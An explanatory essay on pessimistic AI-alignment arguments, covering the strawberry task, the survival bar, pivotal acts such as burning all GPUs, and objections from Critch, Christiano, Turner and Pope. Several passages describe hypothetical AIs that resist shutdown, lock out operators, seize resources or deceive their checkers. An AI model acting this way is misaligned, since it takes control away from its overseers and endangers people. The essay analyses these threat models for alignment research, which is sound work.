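# Minimal success criteria in pessimistic arguments about AI alignment

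## The low bars and what they are meant to show

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to pursue what its makers intend. Much of the public discussion concerns ambitious versions of the problem, such as building an AI that shares human values. Some of the field's most pessimistic writers say they would count it as success if an AI copied a strawberry and then stopped, or if a very powerful AI left some people alive, and they argue that present methods fall short of even these standards. Most of these writers have worked at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Because their criteria are so low, showing that nobody needs a perfectly aligned AI does not refute their argument.

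The pessimists' arguments concern artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which can learn and act across most fields at least as well as people can. Definitions vary. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while a Google DeepMind scheme defines a "competent" AGI as one that matches at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The meaning of "alignment" varies more. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three uses of the word among machine-learning researchers: reliable performance of the tasks people set, deployment that does not worsen harmful social trends, and avoidance of a takeover by AIs with goals of their own. It traces the phrase "AI alignment" to work on takeover, around 2016. The pessimists' criteria also concern takeover,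 even when they describe kitchen tasks. The pessimists are worried about a machine that makes perfect strawberries and then locks out its operators, rather than a chatbot that garbles a jam recipe.

### The strawberry task

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, described the strawberry task to a large audience in February 2018 on the neuroscientist Sam Harris's podcast. In MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, Harris asks why Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics would not keep an AI safe. Yudkowsky answers that people who look for a cleverer English sentence are looking at the wrong part of the problem. He estimates that getting an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to the cells, though not down to the molecules, and put them on a plate "without destroying the whole damned universe" is "already 90% of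 the work, if not 99%".

He chose the task of copying a strawberry cell for cell for three reasons. Nobody can do it today, so the AI would have to invent its own biotechnology, and a system too weak to be dangerous could not do that. The task is also clearly physically possible. Finally, it raises no moral question that anyone would argue about, such as whom a runaway tram should kill (the trolley problem) or what human flourishing is.

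The danger comes from what Yudkowsky calls instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals favour the same means. An AI that cares only about getting those strawberries onto that plate could push its chance of success as close to 1 as possible by building more superintelligent AIs to help, making sure nobody can switch it off, and putting up giant fortresses around the plate. Yudkowsky also cited a shorter version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. None of this requires malice. Yudkowsky told Harris to think of a con man who deceives people because he wants the money, without taking any pleasure in their false beliefs.

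The argument combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Yudkowsky argued for the thesis by imagining that a visitor from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip people make. People would get very good at making paperclips, and they would keep up farming and scientific research so they could continue. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as competent. The example supports the claim that such a mind is possible, but the pessimists need further arguments to show how likely any particular way of training an AI is to produce one.

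Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, later took the task apart. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), assigns a purpose to each piece. Copying at the level of cells forces the AI to be capable. Getting strawberries, as opposed to some other product, shows that its makers can direct it. And if the AI then does nothing else, it is probably corrigible: disposed to let its operators correct it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. (Corrigibility has a formal literature of its own.)

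The wording changed a little between 2018 and 2022. Yudkowsky's condition in the interview was that the universe should survive, though he also spoke of a mind that does one particular thing "and just that thing". Soares's condition is stricter: the AI places the strawberries and then does nothing else. Readers of Soares immediately asked what this could mean. One commenter pointed out that the atoms for a strawberry have to come from somewhere, that the computers draw power, and that inventing the technology would probably change the world a good deal by itself. Another replied that Yudkowsky mainly meant that the AI should not steer the large-scale state of the world, so people could stock a room with supplies, or a football stadium if necessary, and let the AI work inside it. This reading makes the task intelligible, but somebody would have to define "large-scale" before anyone could say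 whether an AI had passed.

### The survival bar

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* gives some forty reasons why he expects the first sufficiently powerful AGI to kill everyone. Before listing them, he says he would accept an AGI that carries out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. "Pivotal" means large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

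A few lines later, Yudkowsky lowers the bar again: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". This is a different standard from the one about a billion deaths. An AGI with a 49% chance of killing every human being meets the earlier standard. An AGI certain to kill exactly two billion people fails it but meets the later one, because six billion people survive. Yudkowsky can treat the standards loosely because he thinks nearly all of the difficulty is in getting from near-certain extinction to anything noticeably better. He expects that a developer who managed that could get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. He does not argue for this separately. It is plausible if an AI either has a reason to remove people or has none, so that outcomes cluster at the extremes, but less plausible if AIs can do harm by degrees.

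Soares endorses the figure in a footnote, saying he is "pretty happy to follow Eliezer" in calling an AGI safe if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks trying to get provable guarantees about such systems is silly.

In MIRI's text of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky requires, besides the engineering feat, "justifiable cause to believe" in advance that this AGI will not kill literally everyone. An AGI that spared people by luck, when nobody had grounds to expect it, would not meet that condition. He does not ask for a proof of alignment, a superintelligence that matches human values exactly, an AI that resolves moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, or certainty that the AI will kill nobody. He also says that he no longer cares which method is used.

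The strawberry task sets a standard for the AI's behaviour, which is to do one job and then stop, while the survival bar concerns the outcome, measured by how many people are alive afterwards.

| | Requires | Allows | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry task | Two strawberries, alike cell for cell, on a plate, made with technology the AI has to invent; then nothing else | Molecular differences; complete indifference to ethics | How much change to the rest of the world counts as "something else"; how reliably the AI must succeed |
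| Survival bar | A decisive engineering feat, with under a 50% chance of more than a billion deaths | Up to a billion deaths; any method; values unlike human ones | How the survivors live and who governs them; how anyone would estimate the probability |

An AI could meet either bar and miss the other. One that copied the strawberries and shut itself off would have harmed nobody, but it would not have done anything decisive, and the next developer's AI would be as dangerous as before. One that performed the decisive feat, left everyone alive and then started projects nobody had asked for would meet the survival bar but fail the requirement to do "nothing else".

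A commenter on Soares's post argued further that an AI that really cared about people would probably fail the strawberry task, because the task requires it to stand idle while 1.8 people die every second and other developers bring the world closer to disaster. If so, good values are not enough to pass, and the task may be harder than the thing it stands in for. He also guessed that an AGI that aimed for a future with lots of dogs would be far easier to build than one that copies a strawberry and stops, though he acknowledged that he had only intuitions to support this. But the objection shows that the strawberry task is a low bar only in the values it requires, since it also demands a great deal of restraint.

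### Aiming before ethics

The low bars support an argument about where the difficulty of alignment lies. Soares thinks the hard parts are much more technical than moral, and that getting an AGI to aim at anything is harder than choosing the target. Yudkowsky had told Harris much the same. In MIRI's transcript, he distinguishes a narrow kind of alignment, such as getting an AI to cure Alzheimer's disease without destroying the rest of the world, from an ambitious kind whose goal is "a happy intergalactic civilization". He said the ethical side of the problem could hardly be less important than the technical side, but that it is less difficult.

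Pessimists argue that present methods could not get a sufficiently powerful AI to copy a strawberry safely, even though the task involves no moral disagreement. They conclude that something other than moral disagreement makes alignment hard, and that this difficulty would remain even if all of humanity agreed on what an AI should do.

This argument is valid but depends mainly on its middle step, which the strawberry example illustrates but does not support. With his estimate of 90 to 99%, Yudkowsky also claims that very little work remains once the AI can do the narrow job. The strawberry task cannot establish this, because it is compatible with the view that aiming an AI and choosing its target are both hard.

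The task may also not be entirely free of human values. Soares says that doing "nothing else" would show that the AI is corrigible, "or really well aligned to a delicate human intuitive notion of inaction". The second possibility involves many human judgements. Whether using a neighbour's electricity counts as part of the job is a small one, and a powerful AI working on a hard task would face a very large number of them. Pessimists can answer that such judgements are far easier to convey than a whole theory of the good. That is probably right, but it is a claim about degrees of difficulty, and it no longer cleanly separates aiming an AI from ethics.

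In a footnote, Soares recommends giving humanity's first AGIs simple, limited goals that end the period of acute risk, and then handing stewardship of the future to some process that can work out what larger aims to give a powerful mind. He thinks it would be prohibitively difficult to make a first AGI that works out and pursues what people would want on reflection, especially since he expects its makers to be short of time.

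### Painting every car pink

Yudkowsky and others had advised keeping the goal small before the strawberry interview, in 2016 articles on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which can be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called such a system a "Genie", in contrast to a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own judgement.

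Arbital gives several reasons why a safe task-directed AI might be easier to build than a Sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during the task. It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. Describing how to do one task safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, may also be simpler than describing everything of value. Even so, building a task-directed AI instead of a Sovereign might only turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one. People who control an obedient and powerful machine will also be tempted to misuse it for as long as they have it.

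The worked example concerned cars. According to Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a safe AI of this kind is one that people could safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink, and "just" to do that. Most of the difficulty sits in the word "just":

- The AI must not fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, or build a second AI that does so.
- It must not paint everything in the world pink to be sure of catching whatever might count as a car.
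- It must not use white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper.
- It must not run over the people standing between the painter and the car, or choose a poisonous paint to save money.
- If someone presses the abort button, any nanomachines it has built must stop too. It is no use if the AI switches off and leaves them running.

The first problem is conveying the goal at all. If an engineer holds a picture of a pink car up to a webcam, the AI receives only pixels. It might learn to seek more pink pixels, or more pictures from the engineer. Arbital gives a similar example with strawberries. One person holds strawberries and other objects up to the camera, and a second person presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. "Strawberries" and "whatever makes that person press the button" fit the training examples equally well, and an AI with the latter goal might study the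 person to find other ways to get the button pressed. The 2018 strawberry task seems to combine these examples, taking the fruit from one and the "just" from the other, and adding a demand for new technology so that no weak system can pass.

The comments under Arbital's page include a long exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with much more faith in machine learning, that bears directly on whether a small task is a lower bar. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a Sovereign would be "a LOT harder" to build than a cautious task-directed AI. He gave some probability to the opposite view, that getting an AI to do anything its makers specify is almost the whole problem and the Sovereign adds perhaps 1% of real difficulty. His statement to Harris is close to this second view. If a Sovereign is much harder to build than a task-directed AI, then a narrow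 job such as the strawberries cannot contain 90 to 99% of the work of ambitious alignment. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant the percentage as a share of the work needed to survive at all. Either way, the figure is better read as emphasis than as an estimate.

Christiano doubted that the small task was the easier target. He did not see how an AI could carry out an instruction without doing harm unless it could predict what its user would regard as harm, and an AI that can predict that could be given much wider discretion. He also did not think its mistakes would be catastrophic, because an AI that acts on its prediction of the user's orders does not need a complete account of human values to predict that the user would not order his own death. Yudkowsky replied that this took the hardest part for granted, since a powerful search through possible plans might find one that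 would kill the user but that he would approve by mistake. Neither persuaded the other. Christiano called it an empirical question how hard such things are to learn, and Yudkowsky worried that nobody would be able to test the part that mattered until a mistake would be fatal.

### Difficult, and possible in principle

These writers repeatedly deny that alignment is impossible. "I'm not concerned that alignment is impossible," Yudkowsky says in MIRI's transcript. He thought the method might not even be very complicated, given a textbook from sixty years in the future. He worried that the careful version of a powerful AI would take two years longer to build than the sloppy one, and that the sloppy one would arrive with nothing in place to defend against it.

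In MIRI's text of *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared the missing knowledge to the ReLU, a function used in neural networks that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For decades, most researchers used sigmoid functions instead, which are more complicated and transmit training signals badly through many layers. The ReLU works much better and is trivially simple, but the field took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects the alignment methods used on the first dangerous systems to be the equivalent of sigmoids, with no second attempt if they fail.

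Soares says that people often think he believes the technical problem is extraordinarily hard, and that this is "flatly false". He regards it as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, which humanity has done many times. He is pessimistic because, as he saw it in 2022, almost nobody was working on the parts he considers central. So the pessimists' claim is about particular methods, a particular research community and a limited amount of time. Showing that some aligned AI could exist does not weaken this claim, though better methods or more time would.

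### A higher bar for "solving" alignment

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered a minimal definition like this but decided against it. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith (2024) says that people have solved the problem when they have avoided a bad form of AI takeover, built the dangerous sort of superintelligent AI agents, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and become able to get a significant portion of those benefits from these agents. If they avoid a takeover without building such agents, he says they have "avoided" the problem. If they build the agents and survive but can do nothing useful with them, they have only "handled" it.

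The pessimists agree with much of this. Carlsmith does not require AIs to share human values, and he does not think people should aim for proofs. He had absorbed a stricter standard from reading Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that people would happily entrust an aligned AI with almost unlimited power, but he rejects it as needlessly ambitious. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (Carlsmith 2025), a reworked version of the notes, keeps the same combination of safety and access to benefits, again without requiring full alignment with human values.

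Carlsmith's notes mention but set aside a definition on which an AGI does something technologically intense "with a strawberry" while having less than a 50% chance of killing everyone. This definition combines two separate bars, the strawberry task and the survival bar, and Yudkowsky's figure was for a billion deaths. Carlsmith sets it aside because it belongs to a particular plan, which is to get safe access to one capability, as minimal as possible, and use it to make the world safer. He wants to describe a state in which people have more fully solved the whole problem, and his definition of success includes the benefits of superintelligence. Under the survival bar, those benefits can come later, provided that a single feat by a single AI gives people time to pursue them, which depends on the feat.

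## Choosing a task that tests enough

A test like the strawberry task has to be hard enough that a harmless machine would fail it. In MIRI's text of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes this point to people who would use AIs only for jobs that seem safe. He writes that if they just need an object that does nothing dangerous, they could try a sponge. A sponge is "very passively safe", meaning that it is too weak to do harm whatever mistakes its makers have made. It meets the half of the strawberry task that requires doing nothing else, but it doesn't put any strawberries on the plate. It also doesn't stop a careless developer from building a dangerous AI six months later.

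A task that a sponge could not do can still be too easy. A reader of Soares's post, who found the strawberries baffling, proposed the Wozniak test, in which a simple robot enters a random home and makes coffee with the tools it finds there. People could easily check whether the robot had affected anything outside the home, and the reader thought that if Yudkowsky was right about alignment, this task should be just as difficult as the strawberry one. A defender of the strawberry task replied that the coffee robot could do its job with far less intelligence. People also understand that job so well that they could attach a camera and steer the robot by remote control. Success under those conditions would give little evidence about an AI whose work people could not follow.

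Copying a strawberry cell for cell should rule out that sort of supervision, since people cannot steer a machine through a task they do not know how to do. How well it rules this out depends on what makes the task hard.

### How much work is in a strawberry

If a strawberry has a volume of 20 cubic centimetres and its cells are a tenth of a millimetre across, each cell fills about a millionth of a cubic centimetre and the fruit contains about 20 million of them. Cells half as wide would raise the figure to 160 million, and cells twice as wide would lower it to 2.5 million. If a bioprinter, a machine that builds tissue by depositing living cells, could place them one at a time, 20 million cells would take nearly eight months at one per second and less than six hours at a thousand per second. These sizes and speeds are round assumptions, but they suggest that the number of cells is not the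 main obstacle. Each cell would also have to be alive, the right shape, the right way round and joined to its neighbours, and the first cells would have to survive until the machine placed the last.

Commenters in a forum discussion disagreed about what kind of difficulty this is. One thought that people are extremely confused about how to make two such strawberries, and that the simplest route might run through nanotechnology or something equally exotic. Another thought that nobody is particularly confused, and offered a plan:

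1. Obtain genetically identical fertilised ovules, the parts of a flower that become seeds. Some plants naturally produce several embryos from one ovule, and breeders could otherwise cross two parents that each carry matching copies of every gene.
2. Learn to grow them into fruit without a parent plant. Biologists have already done some work of this kind with tomatoes.
3. Strip the genome down to the minimum that still counts as a strawberry. Grow the fruit in the dark, in microgravity and at a constant temperature, with growth hormone from outside and perhaps with light as the trigger for each cell division.
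4. Debug this programmable strawberry until it grows the same way every time, then grow two and put them on the plate.

The planner guessed that this would take a thousand people a hundred years, and that they would spend the time learning "millions of little fiddly things about the real world". A critic answered that growth is chaotic. Small differences between two young fruits would increase with each cell division, so something would have to measure and correct the growth as it happened, and control cell death too. The planner accepted much of this, saying that the corrections would have to extend to the size, shape and orientation of individual cells, and that researchers would probably discover that this exact scheme did not work and find better ones.

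The dispute matters because it affects what sort of AI could do the job. If the work consists of many small tasks, people could hand them to weak AIs and direct the project themselves. A sceptic argued that hard science does not divide up neatly. The important decisions require a deep understanding of the field, and a supervisor without it would be like someone with no university mathematics suggesting proof strategies to the mathematician Terence Tao. The sceptic added that if dividing up the work were easy, the AI could do that as well. The planner replied that proving the Riemann hypothesis requires an insight, whereas the strawberry task requires a huge amount of finicky work. In the planner's view, people would remain useful in such work because they can tell when an AI has got stuck without realising it.

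Soares asks for two strawberries that match each other, and a laboratory could make that easier by breeding very simple strawberries. On the podcast *Bankless* in 2023, Yudkowsky instead said, "take this strawberry, and make me another strawberry that's identical". Growing another strawberry from seed can't reproduce the accidents of the original's growth, so the AI would need some way to scan the original and assemble living tissue to match. Yudkowsky's version is therefore much more likely to force the AI to invent new biotechnology.

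Neither version of the task has a deadline. A thousand people with a hundred years and plenty of weak AIs might complete it without ever running a dangerous system, and then it would not have tested what the pessimists wanted it to test. The pessimists have a reason to think nobody will get a hundred years, but it comes from their view of competition between developers and isn't part of the strawberry task.

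### Why the task has to be decisive

The fourth point of *AGI Ruin* supplies the deadline. GPUs, the chips that train and run most large AI systems, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. If the big developers all agreed to hold back, they would only postpone this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely all over the world. In a conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky in September 2021, he put the period in which only a few groups have AGI at three months to two years, and that was his best case. (Richard Ngo is an AI researcher who was less sure than Yudkowsky that alignment is so hard.)

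In points 5 to 7 of its text, MIRI then argues that the one hard task has to be a pivotal act. A developer who builds a weak, safe AI has not made the world safe, because somebody else will build a stronger one. So while few groups have AGI, one of them has to use it for a single very large action that prevents the others from destroying the world. An AI that is safe only because it is weak could not do anything so large.

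Yudkowsky argues for this last claim by asking why nobody has done the large task already. If human intelligence were enough, people could do it now without AGI. They cannot, partly because their opponents do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are. They therefore need a machine that can work out things they could not, and they cannot rely on such a machine to be harmless. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents that.

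This argument does not show that a task people cannot do requires a mind superhuman enough to be dangerous. A machine might be able to do the task because it is faster and cheaper than people. Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), expects speed and low cost to let AIs transform the world well before they understand most of it better than people do. A workforce of such AIs might still be dangerous, but Yudkowsky would need a further argument to show that it must be as dangerous as a single superhuman engineer.

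His usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". He does not recommend it, because self-replicating nanomachines would have to find chips throughout the open world, which would make the task needlessly hard to align. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power the real act would need. He tests alignment proposals by asking how they would help with a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks many clever-sounding methods fail this test, because the systems they apply to either could not do anything so powerful or would not be easy to align if they could. His example of a task that is too weak is GPT-4 posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate, which would be "cool" but would not stop the next developer.

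Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had a different act in mind but did not say what it was. He said it would be easier to align than melting the GPUs and just as unacceptable politically. Not naming the act spares him from defending a plan to destroy other people's property, but it also prevents critics from examining the act whose difficulty is supposed to set the bar.

The AI's field matters as well as its power. Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if a mathematical proof could save the world, he would drop everything to pursue it. He imagined aliens who promise an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. A shallow system with a huge memory of proof patterns might be enough to find such a proof. Nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would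 save the world, so he hoped for an AI that engineers nanosystems. He considered such an AI lethally dangerous, but less so than one that writes AI code or models human psychology in great detail.

The strawberry task fits that hope fairly well. It requires engineering on a tiny scale, can be done in one room, and does not require the AI to understand people. A defender of the task, replying to readers of Soares's post, said it "maps to the pivotal acts I think are most promising", both in difficulty and in the kind of problem it poses. But a real pivotal act would also have to work outside the room, where people might resist it.

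Pessimists deliberately define "pivotal act" narrowly. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* explains that when people learn an event matters less than they had thought, they are tempted to argue that it could still be relevant in some remote way, often as one of many contributions to a large pool of good things. A machine that could tell which statements have proofs in standard set theory would advance mathematics, but it would not by itself prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

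The resulting criterion sets a very low ethical bar but requires a very powerful AI. An AI that destroyed every GPU on Earth without the owners' consent would satisfy Yudkowsky as long as enough people survived. It would not have to be fair, legal or answerable to anyone except its operators. But it would need to be able to impose their will on every government and company in the world, and much of the criticism of pivotal acts starts from this requirement.

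### Objections to pivotal acts

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts most of the pessimists' premises. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction without very careful alignment, and that if the world lets other projects continue after one group has built a safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. He argues that the group will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AGI, and that it can demonstrate these to neutral and influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

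Critch also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to shut down all its rivals by force will struggle to cooperate with other institutions. Its staff will start to distrust each other as the team grows, and if they ever get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them. Other companies will hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their safety, and take more risks to win the race. He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but that AGI developers should not be the ones to plan this.

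A commenter whom Critch addresses as John doubted that demonstrations would lead to regulation. Governments had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, even though people know what plagues are like and nobody makes a fortune from the research. John argued that one group acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than all the major governments acting together, even after counting the damage that Critch described. Critch replied that John was still judging the act without the intentions that have to precede it. Yudkowsky, more bluntly, called Critch's proposal "a fairytale about what you wouldn't need to do in a brighter world" and told him to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler. Critch answered that if he were betting from outside the universe, he might take Yudkowsky's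 side, but that giving up on mainstream institutions was not productive.

About a year later, John wrote that he should lose at least some credit for his prediction because governments had moved slightly closer to banning research into more capable AI. There was still no ban, and he did not expect one. This small concession covers only one year and does not settle whether governments would act in time, but it counts against treating the failure to ban gain-of-function research as decisive.

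In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch recommends that people who think humanity must change course seek to do it through many acts by many people and institutions. He concedes that this is harder to coordinate, but thinks it may be more practicable and require less extreme risks. One outcome he describes is an "AI immune system", which would include a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that physically shut down equipment on which rogue AIs appear to be running. In the comments, Yudkowsky asks who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He explains that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that a plan can sound less scary just because it is vague. He is right about this example, but the same demand for detail applies to the act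 he declined to name to Ngo.

Another commenter defended the search for pivotal acts but disliked the GPU example. They preferred to have an AGI build fast-running emulations of human brains, and then to run thousands of copies of humanity's best thinkers, who could watch AI projects around the world and intervene before anything dangerous happened. They also separated two meanings of "safer". A project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but its refusal may make a disaster more likely. They compared this to American regulators blocking COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from faulty tests but did much more harm by leaving people without tests. An opponent in the same discussion put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2 to 5%. He complained that the definition excludes useful things from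 the start, such as a process with an 80% chance of making a fifth of AI developers take safety seriously each year.

The GPU example has a more practical problem, which a commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* pointed out. Every government would treat a group that melted the world's GPUs as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories. The group would need an AI that could defeat all those governments' armed forces, and would probably have to become a world government. John agreed that melting the GPUs once would not be pivotal, because something would have to stop people from making more. He suggested nanomachines that destroy GPUs, resist removal and otherwise do very little, but did not present this as a realistic plan. The first commenter expected people to find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU.

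This exchange shows a difference between the strawberry task and the act it stands for. The strawberry AI does one job and stops, but whoever prevents other people from building AGI has to keep preventing it. If the AI does this itself, it has to work for years, and the "nothing else" part of the task does not describe it. If people take over once the AI has finished, as they would in the plan with emulated brains, the pivotal act closely resembles the strawberry task.

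### Many weaker systems

Critch mostly disputes who should act and by what means, while Christiano doubts that the world needs a single decisive act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that aligned AIs could together greatly reduce the danger by convincing people that unaligned AI is dangerous, helping with alignment research, and using up the "free energy", meaning the easy opportunities to seize resources that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. The first AI that could build nanotechnology would then appear in a world that slightly weaker AIs had already changed.

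Christiano also objects to the kind of power that pivotal acts require. A laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's computers could impose any other policy it liked, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He says someone would need extreme confidence about the details of policy to prefer this route to ordinary political influence, and he doubts that Yudkowsky has grounds for such confidence. He accepts that a successful ban on powerful AI would be unusual in history, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

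The disagreement extends to how AIs will do big engineering jobs. Point 11 of *AGI Ruin* argues that nobody can train an AI on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, or give it a thousand tries at burning all the GPUs, so its abilities and its good behaviour must both carry over from much safer training. Christiano expects developers to train AIs on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine these abilities in large projects, with many people involved at first. This is close to the plan for growing strawberries with a thousand researchers. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) objected that this kind of argument assumes people will carefully guide the work, which seems optimistic when companies are racing. The commenter added that people might need months or years to understand an AI's design for GPU-burning machines well enough to know that the machines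 would not also attack people or the AI's off-switch. Christiano thinks that research in almost every field is much easier to check than to produce. That is plausible for a design that people can take apart and test, but it helps less if the designer is trying to deceive them and they have only weeks to check it.

Christiano's case is strongest if AI improves gradually, because weaker systems then have time to change the world before stronger ones arrive. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* judged that Christiano had predicted the course of AI somewhat better than Yudkowsky. The commenter also reported second-hand that Christiano now thought a slow takeoff only 40% likely, with "slow" meaning that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. So even Christiano may not be confident that weaker systems will have much time to change the world.

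The pessimists' recommendations have also moved away from an AI that saves the world by force. Yudkowsky has summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", meaning that people should stop building these systems and make humans more intelligent before trying again. Another commenter on the 2026 essay describes MIRI as campaigning for an international treaty to stop AI development. A treaty is a joint act by many states, which is closer to what Critch wanted than to a laboratory with nanomachines. A pivotal act by an AI is therefore no longer the only route to survival that the pessimists take seriously. This does not prove that Yudkowsky was wrong to call Critch's hopes a fairytale, because he may regard a treaty as unlikely and everything else as hopeless.

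### An AI that will not stand idle

The strawberry task is useful evidence about survival only if an AI that could let people survive could also pass it. Alex Turner, the alignment researcher who objected that a caring AI would refuse to stand idle, doubts this. He thinks an AGI that makes lots of dogs would be easier to build than one that passes the strawberry task. He also thinks an AGI that makes lots of diamonds would be only a little harder to build than the dog-making one, but that one that makes as many diamonds as possible would be hard to build. In his view, the difficulty comes from goals that are extreme or very narrow, and the strawberry task has an extremely narrow goal.

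Turner finds the goal unnatural for two reasons. He expects AIs that learn by trial and error to acquire their values much as people do, and he thinks it would be very hard to raise a person whose main value was copying a strawberry and who had few other values, even with a deep understanding of human motivation. He also doubts that a trained mind would "stop on a dime" once it had reached its goal. An AI that learns to solve mazes might begin with a simple habit, such as heading for the red exit whenever it is near. The habit could then grow into planning several moves ahead when the exit is close. After the AI gets out of one maze, the same habits make it look for another. Similarly, if people trained an AI to breed a single puppy, the thinking that produced the first would start again and find a way to produce a second, and the AI would realise that it had to preserve itself to do so.

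Quintin Pope, who has put the chance of doom at around 5%, makes a similar objection to the version from *Bankless*. He argues that nobody could raise a child whose values revolved only around duplicating one strawberry, so Yudkowsky is asking for a way of forming values that is fundamentally different from the human one and may not exist. Pope also denies that a good alignment method must work equally well for every goal. In deep learning, the easiest behaviour to instil is behaviour that developers have many examples of. They have almost no examples of anyone duplicating a strawberry, but many of people following instructions, supervising AIs and acting on ordinary human values. He would therefore train an AI on these broader aims and have it work towards duplicating a strawberry through a long series of research steps under human supervision. He does not want a method that works equally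 well for every goal, because it would make it easy to build an AI obsessed with paperclips.

The task Soares states concerns what the AI does, but much of this objection depends on reading it as a demand for an AI that wants nothing except a strawberry. A baker can make a wedding cake to order without devoting her life to wedding cakes, and an AI could in principle copy a strawberry because its operators asked for one. Pope says that his supervised research AI would not be an example of "strawberry alignment" because it would have many other values. But it would pass if it produced the strawberries and then did nothing else on a large scale. Arbital's task-directed AIs could pass in the same way.

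Pessimists can also accept that a caring AI would fail, because they did not ask for a caring one. Soares wants the first AGIs to have simple and limited goals, and Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expects any alignment method that works to consist almost entirely of "don't think about" whatever the AI does not strictly need to consider. A commenter in another discussion suggested that an AI designing nanotechnology might think only about small physical structures, and not about itself, its operators or the wider world. It would not be tempted to abandon the strawberries and save lives, since it would hardly know that people exist. Someone replied by asking how such an AI could work efficiently, and whether it would need a human operator as soon as anything unexpected happened. This is a serious difficulty, because the more an AI has to handle on its own, the harder it is to keep the rest of the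 world out of its thoughts.

When another commenter asked Turner why there would be no solution, he clarified that he meant no reasonable solution, and that the strawberry task might be significantly harder than aligning an AI for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky had told Ngo the year before that his theory of intelligence rules out very little, and that with his imagined textbook from the future, people could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. If so, a mind that wants only a strawberry is also possible, but this does not answer Turner, who was comparing how hard the two tasks are for people without that textbook.

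Turner's account of why minds do not stop also gives the pessimists some support. An AI that preserves itself to breed more puppies is an example of instrumental convergence, and it might compete with people for land and energy if it became powerful enough. So even if an AI that makes lots of dogs is easier to build than one that copies a strawberry and stops, it might not meet the survival bar. Turner would have to add that the same training could make an AI care enough about people.

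If Turner and Pope are right, developers would have to look at how an AI failed the task before drawing conclusions about alignment:

| What happens | What the developers could conclude |
|---|---|
| The AI cannot make the strawberries | It is not capable enough. They have learned nothing about its aims |
| It refuses, or leaves to help people | They do not control it. It may still have good values, and people may survive |
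| It makes the strawberries and then goes on making more | They could not give it a limited task. How dangerous this is depends on what it does to get materials and avoid shutdown |
| It makes the strawberries but locks out its operators or harms people | The pessimists' warning was correct for this system |
| They find no way to make copying a strawberry an AI's only goal | Their methods cannot instil every goal. They may still work for broader or more familiar ones |

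The last result would worry someone who thinks survival depends on an AI that does one enormous engineering job and nothing else. It would worry Christiano much less, because he expects many AIs with ordinary training to reduce the danger together, and none of them would need such a narrow goal.

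## Getting the system to pursue the chosen task

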